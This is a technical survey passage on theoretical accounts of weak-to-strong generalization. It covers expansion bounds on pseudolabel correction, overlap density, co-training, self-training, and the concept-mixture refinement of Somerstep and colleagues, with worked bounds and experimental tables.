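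The theorems work with any definition of similarity, but counting more reviews as neighbours strengthens expansion and makes robustness harder to achieve. If each review is its own only neighbour, every student is robust, but c is zero because no mislabelled review has a correctly labelled neighbour. If all reviews of the same class are neighbours, expansion is as strong as it can be, but a student is robust only if it gives the whole class one label.

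### The bound for pseudolabel correction

The argument treats each class separately. Take the covered examples of one class. Let α be the share that the teacher labels wrongly, which must be less than half, and let d be the share on which the trained student disagrees with the teacher. Let m be the share of correctly labelled examples that the student gets wrong, and b the share of mislabelled examples that it gets right. With two possible labels, the student disagrees with the teacher in exactly these cases, so

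d = (1 − α)m + αb

student's error = (1 − α)m + α(1 − b)

Subtracting one line from the other gives

student's error = d + α − 2αb

If b is zero, every disagreement adds to the teacher's errors. Expansion and robustness together ensure that b is larger. Suppose for simplicity that the student is robust everywhere. It is right on a share 1 − m of the correctly labelled examples, so by expansion at least a share c(1 − m) of the mislabelled examples have a neighbour in that group. The student gives each of these the same label as its neighbour. That label is correct, because both examples belong to the same class. Therefore b is at least c(1 − m), and

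student's error ≤ d + α − 2αc(1 − m)

Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues removes m, which cannot be measured without correct labels. It requires q to be less than ¾(1 − 2α), and it requires the student to disagree with the teacher or fail to be robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples. For a fully robust student, this ensures that m is at most a quarter. If ρ is the share of examples at which the student is not robust, the theorem states

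student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + ρ × 2α/(1 − 2α)

A fully robust student is therefore guaranteed to beat its teacher if d, the share of examples on which the two disagree, is less than 1.5cα. A student that disagrees with the teacher as often as the correct labels do has d = α, so it is guaranteed to beat the teacher if c is above two thirds.

A student that copies its teacher has d = 0, but it is not robust. It changes its answer when a paraphrase replaces "incredible" with "horrible", so ρ is large and the bound does not guarantee any gain.

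More disagreement makes this bound worse, whereas in the misfit theorems a larger misfit means a larger gain. The two results are compatible. A robust student must disagree with its teacher to correct it, so d cannot fall to zero when there is expansion. For a given c, any disagreement beyond what the corrections require comes from new mistakes.

### The bound for uncovered examples

For coverage expansion, let u be the student's error rate on the uncovered examples in one class. Suppose again that the student is robust everywhere, and that uncovered examples expand at rate c to both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled examples.

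The uncovered examples that the student gets wrong have neighbours among at least a share cu of the correctly labelled examples. The student repeats its wrong answer on those neighbours and so disagrees with the teacher. The uncovered examples that it gets right have neighbours among at least a share c(1 − u) of the mislabelled examples. There the student repeats its right answer and disagrees with the teacher again. Adding the two gives

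d ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u)

and solving for u gives

u ≤ (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

This is the main part of Theorem 4.2. The full theorem replaces the right-hand side with q if q is larger, and adds (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) times the share of uncovered examples at which the student is not robust. The theorem applies if d plus that share is less than c(1 − q − α). If the teacher is wrong on 20 per cent of covered examples, the student disagrees with it on 25 per cent, and c is 1, a robust student is wrong on at most 8.3 per cent of uncovered examples.

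Keeping only the labels the teacher is most confident in reduces α. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that stricter filtering can make the covered examples less similar to the uncovered ones, which undermines the assumption behind the bound.

### Students that are robust only on average

Earlier expansion bounds required a classifier to give every paraphrase of a review the same label, for most or all reviews. This amounts to robustness against an adversary who picks the worst paraphrase, and few classifiers achieve it. Lang and colleagues relax the requirement. They call a student η-robust at an example if it gives a random neighbour, such as a paraphrase, a different label with probability at most η.

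The proof then needs a stronger form of expansion. Suppose a group of reviews is connected to many mislabelled ones, but mostly through very rare paraphrases. An η-robust student could be inconsistent on exactly those paraphrases, so the corrections would not spread. Lang and colleagues therefore weight each pair of neighbours by the product of their probabilities. Robust expansion requires the neighbourhood to remain large even after removing any set of neighbours whose connections make up at most a share η of the total weight.

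With this change, both theorems hold for η-robust students. If a student labels an example and a random neighbour differently 1 per cent of the time on average, then by Markov's inequality it fails to be 0.1-robust on at most 10 per cent of examples. Raising η lowers this limit but makes robust expansion harder to satisfy.

### Measuring expansion on the film reviews

Two real reviews are almost never paraphrases of each other, so Lang and colleagues had to construct neighbours. They used a pretrained paraphrase model to rewrite a mislabelled review without either of the teacher's words, which produced an uncovered neighbour. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the teacher's word for the correct label. In their example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". They used a classifier trained on correct labels to discard paraphrases that seemed to change the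 review's true class.

They trained the SentenceBERT student five times, each time on a different 80 per cent of the covered reviews. They estimated c as a ratio. The numerator is the share of mislabelled reviews whose constructed neighbour the student classified correctly, and the denominator is the share of correctly labelled reviews that it classified correctly. The table shows the smallest expansion, the largest disagreement and the largest student error from the five runs. The last column gives the value of c above which the bound would guarantee a gain.

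| Covered reviews | Teacher's error α | Disagreement d | Measured c | Bound | Student's error | c needed for a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.848 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Favourable | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.497 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

These bounds come from a tighter version of Theorem 4.1, which calculates the largest possible m instead of assuming that it is a quarter. Combining the formula for d with the lower limit on b gives

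m ≤ (d − αc) / (1 − α − αc)

For hostile reviews, m is at most 0.034, so the student must correct at least 82 per cent of the teacher's mistakes. Its error is then at most 0.05. For favourable reviews, m could be as large as 0.25, and the student might correct only 37 per cent of the mistakes. The new mistakes could outnumber the corrections, so the bound is higher than the teacher's error. The simpler formula in Theorem 4.1 gives bounds of 0.09 for hostile reviews and 0.37 for favourable ones.

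Most of the difference between the classes' bounds comes from the expansion c. If the favourable reviews had the same expansion as the hostile ones, with everything else unchanged, their bound would fall from 0.37 to 0.07. If the hostile reviews had the favourable reviews' lower expansion, their bound would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a gain.

The student's error of 0.35 on favourable reviews comes from the worst run. The student's average error was 0.31, slightly below the teacher's 0.33, but the standard deviation between runs was almost 0.05. The data don't show that the student reliably corrects the teacher's errors in this class, or that it is usually worse than the teacher.

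For uncovered reviews, Lang and colleagues measured expansion to the correctly labelled reviews and to the mislabelled ones separately.

| Uncovered reviews | Expansion to correctly labelled | Expansion to mislabelled | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Favourable | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are better than guessing, but only because the theorem uses both kinds of expansion. A weaker theorem that uses only expansion to correctly labelled reviews gives a bound of d/(c(1 − α)) for a robust student, which is 0.84 for hostile reviews and 0.58 for favourable ones, both worse than guessing. The bound for hostile reviews is also sensitive to small changes in d. With the rounded figures in the tables, raising d from 0.12 to 0.13 would increase the bound from about 0.35 to 0.64.

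### What the measurement cannot establish

Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion over all the sets that a sufficiently simple hypothesis class can produce. But the estimate requires finding the set that expands least, and they know of no efficient way to do this. Training five students is only a heuristic search for that set. Other students from the same class could have a lower c, so the measured value guarantees nothing about students other than those five.

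For the five students, the proof needs expansion only for the sets they produced. The measured c is then informative, but it is close to the result it is supposed to explain, because it shows how often the student was right on correctly worded paraphrases of mislabelled reviews. If the student is robust, it must be right on the mislabelled reviews too. Much of the explanation therefore depends on robustness, but Lang and colleagues left the robustness term out when they calculated the bounds.

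The measurement also relies on correct labels throughout, so it can explain a gain afterwards but cannot predict one from weak labels alone. The evidence comes from one dataset and one very simple teacher. In at least one later test on images, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the correction bound to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain tissue. The student's error was 0.17, below both the bound of 0.32 and the teacher's error.

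### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

Expansion is an abstract property, and its definition doesn't identify which examples make it large. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) assume that examples can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. They suggest that examples containing both patterns, called overlap points, make expansion large. The overlap density is the share of the data made up of overlap points.

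For example, a review might call a film horrible and also complain about wooden acting. The teacher labels it correctly because of the word "horrible", which is the easy pattern. The student can learn from this label that wooden acting, the hard pattern, goes with negative reviews, and can then classify a review that mentions only the acting. The student needs reviews with both patterns because those with only the easy pattern contain no information about the hard one, and the teacher's labels are too unreliable to learn from when only the hard pattern is present.

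Shin and colleagues apply the proof by Lang and colleagues to this case. They assume expansion from correctly labelled overlap points to mislabelled examples that have only the hard pattern. If ε is the teacher's error on hard-only examples, d the student's disagreement with it there, and m the share of correctly labelled overlap points that the student gets wrong, a robust student satisfies

error on hard-only examples ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − m)

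This formula is the same as the previous one, except that the correctly labelled neighbours must be overlap points. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a later study of convolutional networks, also uses data with easy and hard patterns to analyse label correction early in training.

Real examples are not marked with the patterns they contain, so Shin and colleagues classify the examples on which the teacher is least confident as hard-only. Among the rest, they count those most similar to hard-only examples as overlap points. They varied the share of overlap points in the student's training data on 19 language datasets, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points. With too few, the student could do worse than its teacher, and with many, its accuracy approached that of a student trained on correct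 labels.

These tests don't fully separate overlap from label quality. The method looks for overlap points only where the teacher is confident, so a larger share of them probably also means fewer wrong labels. An experiment on artificial data separates the two better. The teacher and student were both logistic regressions, and the researchers set the hard features to zero for the teacher. Adding overlap points raised the student's accuracy mainly on hard-only examples. Adding easy-only examples did not help there, although their labels were reliable too.

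The artificial student had no pretraining, but its inputs already contained the hard pattern as separate numbers. Shin and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on labels from simple rules and used the raw inputs to find overlap points. The gains still followed overlap density, though less clearly than with neural networks. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the weaker representation, which made overlap points harder to detect.

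### Where robustness could come from

In the film-review experiment, SentenceBERT provides the student's features. The paraphrase model and GPT-4 only construct neighbours for measuring expansion. The student never trains on their output, so it would be just as accurate without them, though there would be less evidence of expansion.

The connections between reviews depend on the reviews and the chosen definition of similarity. The student must contribute robustness. SentenceBERT helps because its training places texts with similar meanings close together, so a linear classifier tends to give them the same label. The theorems don't require robustness to come from pretraining, and two older lines of research obtain it in other ways.

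Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied examples with two separate descriptions, called views. For a university web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of links that point to it. A link with the text "my advisor" suggests that the page belongs to a faculty member. A classifier that uses link text can label pages for a classifier that uses page text, and vice versa.

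Blum and Mitchell assume that either view is enough to identify the class, and that the two views are independent among pages of the same class. The link classifier's mistakes are deterministic, but they act as random noise for a student that uses only page text. Blum and Mitchell prove that if the target is learnable from randomly mislabelled examples, unlabelled pages are enough to turn a classifier only slightly better than chance into one with arbitrarily high accuracy.

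Lang and colleagues show that this is a special case of their theory. Let two pages be neighbours if they have the same text. A student that sees only the text must give them the same label, so it is robust without any training. Independence gives expansion with c = 1 and q = 0, and both bounds become

student's error ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α)

If α is 0.2 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 26 per cent of examples, the student's error is at most 10 per cent. If it disagrees on only 20 per cent, its error is zero. These bounds are possible because the student's restricted input excludes the evidence that misleads the teacher. However, the independence assumption is very strong, and Blum and Mitchell regard their theorem as a reason to doubt that the assumption is realistic.

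Robustness can also come from the training procedure. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyses self-training, in which a student model learns from an earlier model's predictions. The paper defines neighbours through small changes to the input and through data augmentation, which creates altered copies of an example, such as a cropped image. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the weak labels and the inconsistency of its own predictions under these changes.

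Their version of expansion compares any small part of a class with its whole neighbourhood, which must be at least c times as large. For this result, c must be greater than 3, and the teacher must be wrong on less than a third of every class. If μ is the share of examples for which an allowed change alters the true label, then

student's error ≤ (2 × teacher's error + 2cμ) / (c − 1)

With c = 6, a teacher with an error rate of 10 per cent produces a student with an error rate of at most 4 per cent plus 2.4μ. Wei and colleagues show that suitable mixtures of Gaussian clusters, one for each class, have this much expansion when neighbours are points a small distance apart, with no pretrained model involved. *COSMOS* (2026) similarly uses neighbourhoods based on input transformations to justify learning from pseudolabels in federated learning, where many devices contribute to training without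 pooling their data.

Expansion in these examples is a property of the whole distribution, not of the training set. Two training images are usually too far apart to be neighbours, so Wei and colleagues had to look for expansion among realistic images in the output of BigGAN, a pretrained image generator. Lang and colleagues later used language models in a similar way to produce paraphrases. Both groups used the generators to test the assumption, but the generators are not part of the theorems.

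The self-training bound would not apply to the film reviews. It counts examples the teacher leaves unlabelled as teacher errors, so the teacher would have to label at least two thirds of the reviews, but it labels only 6 per cent. Lang and colleagues adapted a version of the bound to their setting. Even on the favourable reviews that the teacher labels, this version requires expansion above 0.49 from mislabelled to correctly labelled reviews, and they measured 0.32.

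Architecture can also make a student's predictions somewhat more consistent. A network that averages its features over all positions in an image gives much the same answer when an object moves. For text, label-preserving changes are harder to specify by hand, because replacing a few words can reverse a review's meaning. If researchers used GPT-4 to write paraphrases and trained a student to treat them alike, the student would not need pretrained features, but it would still depend on GPT-4's pretraining.

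A simpler test, suggested by co-training, would be to delete "incredible" and "horrible" from the bag-of-words student's input so that it could not copy the teacher's rule. The student would have to learn from the other words, and it could gain if those words were roughly independent of the teacher's two words within each class. Lang and colleagues tested neither this nor an untrained neural network. Their comparison shows that pretrained features were enough for a gain on these reviews, but not that they were necessary.

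## Transfer-learning accounts in which the student already holds the concept

A student may be able to do a task well but not do so by default. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of its existing abilities to use. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this idea in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. The theory leads them to reject plain training on weak labels, a method that the misfit and expansion theorems support.

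In the main example, GPT-3.5 has to learn to answer questions in the voice of a pirate. It can already write like a pirate and recall many facts, but it normally answers as a standard assistant. The teacher, a small model called Falcon-7B-Instruct, follows an instruction to talk like a pirate but gets many facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne, in pirate style. The correct answer is Paul Newman. The goal is for the student to pick up the teacher's style without its mistakes.

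### The student as a mixture of concepts

The theory describes the student as a mixture of latent concepts, which are different ways of answering that a pretrained model holds and that a prompt or further training can bring out. The probability that the student gives answer y to question x is

P(y | x) = Σₖ pₖ P(y | x, k)

where pₖ is the prior weight of concept k, meaning how much the student relies on that concept before it sees any weak labels. The target puts all the weight on one concept, the right one. Given that concept, it answers exactly as the student would. The teacher also uses the right concept, but in a corrupted form.

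For the proofs, Somerstep and colleagues assume that each concept is a linear rule. Under concept k, the answer to input x is βₖ·x plus noise with variance σ², where βₖ is a vector of weights. The right concept has weights β* and prior probability p*. A biased teacher uses other weights, β_T, and a noisy teacher uses β* but adds extra noise. They also assume that the concepts' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the teacher's vector is at right angles to that of every wrong concept. A single number, the alignment a = β*·β_T, then measures the teacher's quality, and it equals 1 when β_T = β*.

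The paper also shows that a student could in principle filter out a teacher's errors under a weaker assumption, which is that the target lies somewhere in the convex hull of the student's concepts (the set of all their weighted averages). This assumption is realizability for a student whose hypothesis class consists of mixtures of its concepts. As in the misfit theorems, the student moves to the point in the hull nearest to the weak labels and keeps only the errors that the hull can represent. With ten concepts, the hull extends from the target in at most nine directions. If the teacher makes independent errors of variance 1 on 1,000 inputs, the student's expected squared error is therefore at most 9/1,000.

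Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts, so developers can't carry out this projection directly. Somerstep and colleagues therefore compare two procedures that don't need the list.

### A lower bound for plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only to a limited extent. Somerstep and colleagues represent this by fitting the weak labels with a penalty on moving away from the student's starting point, β₀ = Σₖ pₖβₖ. With penalty strength η, the student on average ends up at

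β_S = γβ_T + (1 − γ)β₀, where γ = 1/(1 + η)

This is a point on the line between the teacher and the original student. Its squared distance from the target is

γ²‖β_T − β*‖² + (1 − γ)²‖β₀ − β*‖² + 2γ(1 − γ)(1 − p*)(1 − a)

Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound of this form, with the last term counted once instead of twice. A weak penalty leaves the teacher's error in place, a strong one leaves the student's reliance on wrong concepts, and an intermediate one leaves some of both. Adding more weak labels does not help, because the formula describes the average result, not the effect of a small sample.

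For example, suppose the student puts weight 0.9 on one wrong concept and 0.1 on the right one, and the teacher's weights have length 1 and alignment 0.8. The original student's error is 1.62 and the teacher's is 0.40. The best choice, γ = 0.87, gives an error of 0.37.

That is still slightly better than the teacher. If the teacher is imperfect and its weights have length 1, a small enough penalty always brings the student's average weights closer to the target than the teacher's weights are. The proposition therefore shows that plain fine-tuning cannot reach the target, though it can still improve on the teacher. The proposition also requires the teacher to be biased. If the teacher's errors are pure noise, β_T equals β*, and fitting enough weak labels without any penalty recovers the target.

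### Relabelling the data with the student's help

The alternative is refinement, in which the student itself produces better labels:

1. For each training question, put several other questions and the teacher's answers to them into the student's prompt.
2. Ask the student to answer the question, and use its answer as the new label.
3. Fine-tune the student on the new labels, without the examples in the prompt.

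The procedure relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In the mixture model, this amounts to applying Bayes' rule. After the student reads examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the weight of concept k becomes proportional to

pₖ × P(y₁ | x₁, k) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, k)

Suppose a pirate-style answer, even a false one, is three times as likely under the pirate concept as under the standard one. If the pirate concept starts with a weight of 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 against it. Two such examples make the odds even, and five make them 27 to 1 in favour. The student then answers as a pirate but uses its own knowledge. With examples from Falcon in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman.

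Theorem 4.3 bounds the expected squared error of a student trained on n_re refined labels, each produced with n examples in the prompt. For a biased teacher and d input features, it is at most a constant times

dσ²/n_re + ((1 − p*)/p*) × exp(−na²/(36σ²))

The first term is the usual error from estimating d weights from a finite sample. The second comes from the weight the student still gives to wrong concepts when it produces the labels. This second term shrinks exponentially because each example multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept.

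The table gives the second term for a teacher with alignment 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Prior weight of the right concept | 20 examples | 40 examples | 78 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| One in a million | 29,000 | 820 | 0.95 |
| 0 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

A student that starts with very little weight, p*, on the right concept needs only a few times as many examples as one that starts with much more, because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/p*. But if the weight is exactly zero, no number of examples is enough, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero. The quality of the teacher matters more, since halving its alignment from 0.8 to 0.4 quadruples the number of examples required.

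For a noisy teacher whose extra noise has variance τ², the exponent is −n/(16(σ² + τ²)). With τ² = 1 and the other values from the first row, the noisy teacher needs about 63 examples to reach the 0.26 that the biased teacher reaches with 20.

These figures illustrate how the term behaves but do not predict actual errors, because the theorem omits constant factors. The proof also bounds the probability that the example questions are unrepresentative. That bound shrinks only as exp(−na²/9), slower than the rate in the theorem when the noise variance is below 1/4, and is still about 0.06 at 40 examples.

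### Pirates, mathematics and analogies

Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In the pirate experiment, four small models answered 100 general questions as pirates. The students trained on either these answers or refined ones, with five examples in each prompt. The researchers then tested the students on two sets of 100 questions without telling them to talk like pirates. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style.

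Plain fine-tuning taught the style but substantially lowered the content score, especially when the teacher's answers were worse. Refinement kept the content score near or above the unchanged student's. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also compared refinement with versions of two methods from Burns and colleagues. The first was bootstrapping, in which the teacher trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The second used a confidence term, which the researchers could not add without access to the model's weights, so they instead trained the student on two answers to each question, the teacher's and its own. The table shows the averages over the four teachers.

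| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Teacher's and student's answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

On TruthfulQA, refinement matched the style score of bootstrapping with almost twice the content score. On AlpacaEval, its style score was 1.3 points lower and its content score 2.9 points higher. Training on both answers preserved the content but transferred much less of the style, as one would expect if it kept the model close to the original student.

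In the mathematics experiment, the researchers trained three small models on correct solutions to serve as teachers. The teachers then solved about 30 to 60 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and about 5 to 10 per cent of those in the harder MATH set. Plain fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo with any teacher on either dataset, and often made it substantially worse. Refinement improved it with only two or three examples per prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement was better than plain fine-tuning, but the improvement over the unchanged model was limited.

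The third task was to explain scientific topics through analogies. The teachers scored roughly 5 to 7.5 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 to 8 for use of analogies. Refinement again transferred the style without reducing accuracy. Style scores improved further in a variant where the student first described the teacher's style in one sentence and then followed that description when answering the questions.

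The pirate and analogy tasks suit the theory well because a large chat model can already do both when asked. The experiments show that refinement can bring out such an ability, but they are weaker evidence that a typical task corresponds to a concept the student already holds. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover the conditions of the experiments. With five examples, the second term in the first row of the earlier table would be 3.7, which is more than the squared distance of 2 between any two concepts. However, a real answer contains many words, so it may be much stronger evidence for a concept than a single noisy number.

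### Which baseline the student has to beat

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization occurs only if the student does better than the same strong model without weak supervision. By their account, Burns and colleagues compared the student with its teacher but not with the strong model before fine-tuning. A student could pass this usual test simply because it was already better than its teacher before fine-tuning.

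The table shows how far the two comparisons can differ under the formula for plain fine-tuning. It covers two students, with the same teacher as before and γ = 0.8. Each student has one wrong concept, which carries the remaining prior weight.

| Prior weight of the right concept | Student's error before | Teacher's error | Student's error after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
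| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The second student has a much larger gain, even though training on weak labels multiplied its error by about 50. Any amount of weak training harms this student. Most of a real student's apparent recovery can also come from what it could do before weak training, as in the *Trust Functions* example.

The objection is decisive for a developer deciding whether to train on weak labels, since the developer can always leave the model alone. The usual comparison, between student and teacher, is still useful for studying why a student doesn't copy its teacher's mistakes, which the misfit and expansion theorems address. This comparison is also the more demanding test when the student cannot do the task before training, for instance because its output head is new and gives random answers. Any useful labels would then improve on the student's starting point.

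Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain training often leaves the student performing worse than its weak supervisors when the data distribution changes.

The strong model without weak training is also not always a well-defined baseline. In the pirate task, the unchanged student is excellent on content and poor on style, so whether the trained student beats it depends on how much each score counts. Its performance also depends on the prompt. The main experiments used two baselines, the unchanged student and one fine-tuned directly on the weak labels. A student with weak examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning already produces the refined labels, so adding it as a baseline would show how much of the improvement requires the final round of training.

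### When refinement chooses the wrong concept

Refinement is limited by how well the student recognizes the concept. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the student makes mistakes in recognizing it. In the paper's model, the target itself can be a mixture, and the teacher's errors can differ from those the student would expect of a weak model.

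They show that refined labels follow a mixture of the student's concepts with weights

p̂ₖ = Σⱼ qⱼ × P(student infers k | the concept is j)

where qⱼ is the correct weight of concept j. If there is one right concept and the student identifies it 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the refined labels come from wrong concepts. Producing more labels in the same way does not correct this, because the student then learns the same mixture more precisely. Plain training also has an irreducible error in this model, as in Proposition 3.2.

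This result is compatible with Theorem 4.3, in which the error disappears only as the number of examples in each prompt grows. With a fixed number of examples, a wrong concept keeps some weight unless it gives those examples zero probability.

A more serious problem arises when the teacher's mistakes resemble another concept. Theorem 4.3 excludes this case by requiring the teacher's weights to be perpendicular to every wrong concept. Suppose instead that β_T = 0.6β* + 0.8β₂, where β₂ is a wrong concept. The teacher's squared distance is 0.8 from the right concept but only 0.4 from the wrong one. Each further example then tends to favour β₂, and the error of the refined labels approaches 2, compared with the teacher's 0.8. The student's own knowledge increases the error here because it replaces the teacher's mixture of right and wrong concepts with the wrong concept alone.

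In an example from the first paper, the weak labels were short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs, into which Somerstep and colleagues had inserted factual errors. The goal was for the student to write about women more often without becoming less accurate. When the researchers asked the student to infer the values behind these labels, it inferred toxic ones, because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements. They switched to asking it to improve each biography without inferring anything. Before training, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about women in 71 per cent of its stories and scored 8.97 out of 10 for accuracy. Training on the faulty biographies changed these figures to 100 per cent and 7.80, and training on the improved ones changed them to 96 per cent and 9.03.

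The first paper also extends refinement to hidden Markov models, which generate text from a sequence of unobserved states. The refined label then converges to the right one if two conditions hold. The right concept must have a positive prior weight. It must also be easier to tell the wrong concepts from the right one in the teacher's text than to tell the teacher's text from the student's own version of the right concept, with an allowance for the breaks between examples.

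The 2025 paper proves that an idealized procedure can do better than refinement. The procedure takes a large sample of outputs from the student and another from the teacher, splits each sample into its component concepts, and matches the teacher's components to the student's. The final model draws its answers from the student's components, weighted by the proportions of the matching components in the teacher's sample. With enough data, it converges to the target, provided that the concepts are statistically distinguishable and the teacher's errors are too small to cause a wrong match.

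Somerstep and colleagues tried a simplified version on the pirate task. They grouped the student's outputs into clusters, chose the cluster most similar to the teacher's answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The student never trained on the teacher's weak labels, which were used only to select among its own outputs. It learned the style and kept its accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the style, and plain training reduced accuracy.

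On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with refinement than with plain weak training, but worse than when it trained on solutions by GPT-4o. This last comparison is weak evidence for the theory's irreducible error, because GPT-4o is a different and stronger model whose solutions may be better for reasons unrelated to identifying the right concept.

### Learning a feature within a known subspace

Once the student in the mixture model has the right concept, it can compute the target exactly. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes only that the student starts with rough information about where the relevant feature lies. The student must still learn the feature itself, and the paper follows its weights through many steps of training.

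They study reward modelling with an input x of d numbers. The true reward is a sum over several tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each task depends on x only through one direction θₖ. Pretraining is assumed to have given the student, for each task, a subspace of much smaller dimension s that contains this direction. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The neurons for the target task start in nearly random directions within that task's subspace. The teacher is a smaller network that has already learned the target task, and its neurons point almost exactly along that task's direction.

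At each step, the student draws an input from its own distribution, the teacher scores the input, the algorithm transforms the score, and the student takes a gradient step. Awano and Suzuki prove that about s^1.5 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a constant fraction of the target neurons to align closely with the target direction. This number doesn't depend on d, because the student's distribution lies almost entirely in the target subspace.

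Transforming the teacher's score is an important part of the result. Suppose the reward for the target task is the polynomial t⁴ − 6t² + 3, where t = θ·x. If z is a neuron's current alignment with θ, direct training improves z at a rate proportional to z³. The algorithm instead limits the teacher's score to a small range and replaces each score r with r × exp(r), which makes the rate proportional to z. In a subspace of 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.09, where z is about 128 times as large as z³, so the neuron starts moving toward θ much sooner.

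The theorem does not prove a gain on the target task. The smallest alignment error it allows is at least on the order of the teacher's error or the share of inputs from outside the subspace, whichever is larger. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its teacher because it learns the target direction and keeps its abilities on other tasks, which the specialized teacher lacks.

Their second result concerns those other abilities. For a neuron belonging to another task, the loss of alignment with that task's direction is at most on the order of

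(overlap with the target subspace)² + ε + χ/√s

where ε is the permitted alignment error on the target task. The factor χ is small if the other task has many neurons or a small weight in the reward, compared with the target task. The overlap is the length of the part of the neuron's starting weights that lies in the target subspace. If all three terms are small, the neuron stays close to its original direction.

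For comparison, they analyse ordinary fine-tuning on noisy but unbiased labels for the target task, with inputs spread over all d dimensions. If another task's direction is too similar to the target direction, many of that task's neurons turn towards the target direction before the target neurons have learned it, and the network then loses the other task's feature.

A simulation was consistent with this. It used two tasks, 1,024 input dimensions and 128-dimensional subspaces, with an alignment of 0.3 between the two tasks' directions. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, well-initialized target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the neurons for the other task stayed at about 1. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged, but the neurons for the other task had an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

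Weak labels do not protect the other task. The two procedures also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, and the guarantee is no worse when the teacher's error is zero. An algorithm that drew inputs from the target subspace and applied the same transformation to nearly perfect labels would also preserve the other features. Awano and Suzuki note that explicit regularization could probably prevent the forgetting.

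The analysis covers only the first layer, so the theorem shows that the student keeps the features the other tasks need, but not that it still performs as well on those tasks. Training the second layer on the teacher's scores, which contain no information about the other tasks, could still erase those tasks from the student's output. The analysis also requires the target reward to be an even function, one that gives the same value for t and −t.

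### Whether the concepts could exist without pretraining

The proofs require the student to have the right concepts or subspaces, but they don't depend on how it got them. For a small problem, a programmer could supply the concepts directly. Suppose ten linear formulas are the only plausible rules for predicting some quantity. A program could give each formula a prior weight of 0.1 and apply Bayes' rule to the weak labels. If the formulas satisfy the other conditions of Theorem 4.3, the theorem applies to this program as it does to a language model, even though the program has no pretraining.

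Somerstep and colleagues cite a theorem by Pathak and colleagues that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can compute the required weighted average for a given list of linear concepts. But the theorem only shows that suitable network weights exist. It does not suggest that a network with random weights would hold the right concepts or apply Bayes' rule to examples in its prompt. Somerstep and colleagues assume that language models acquire both the concepts and this ability by imitating the distribution of their training data.

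A huge number of random concepts could not feasibly replace pretraining, because finding even one that roughly matches the target would take an impossible amount of computation. With 100 input features, a random direction has an alignment of at least 0.8 with the target only about once in 10²³ attempts. Computation remains an obstacle even though, by Theorem 4.3, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p*. Many of the random concepts would also resemble one another, making the best one harder to identify.

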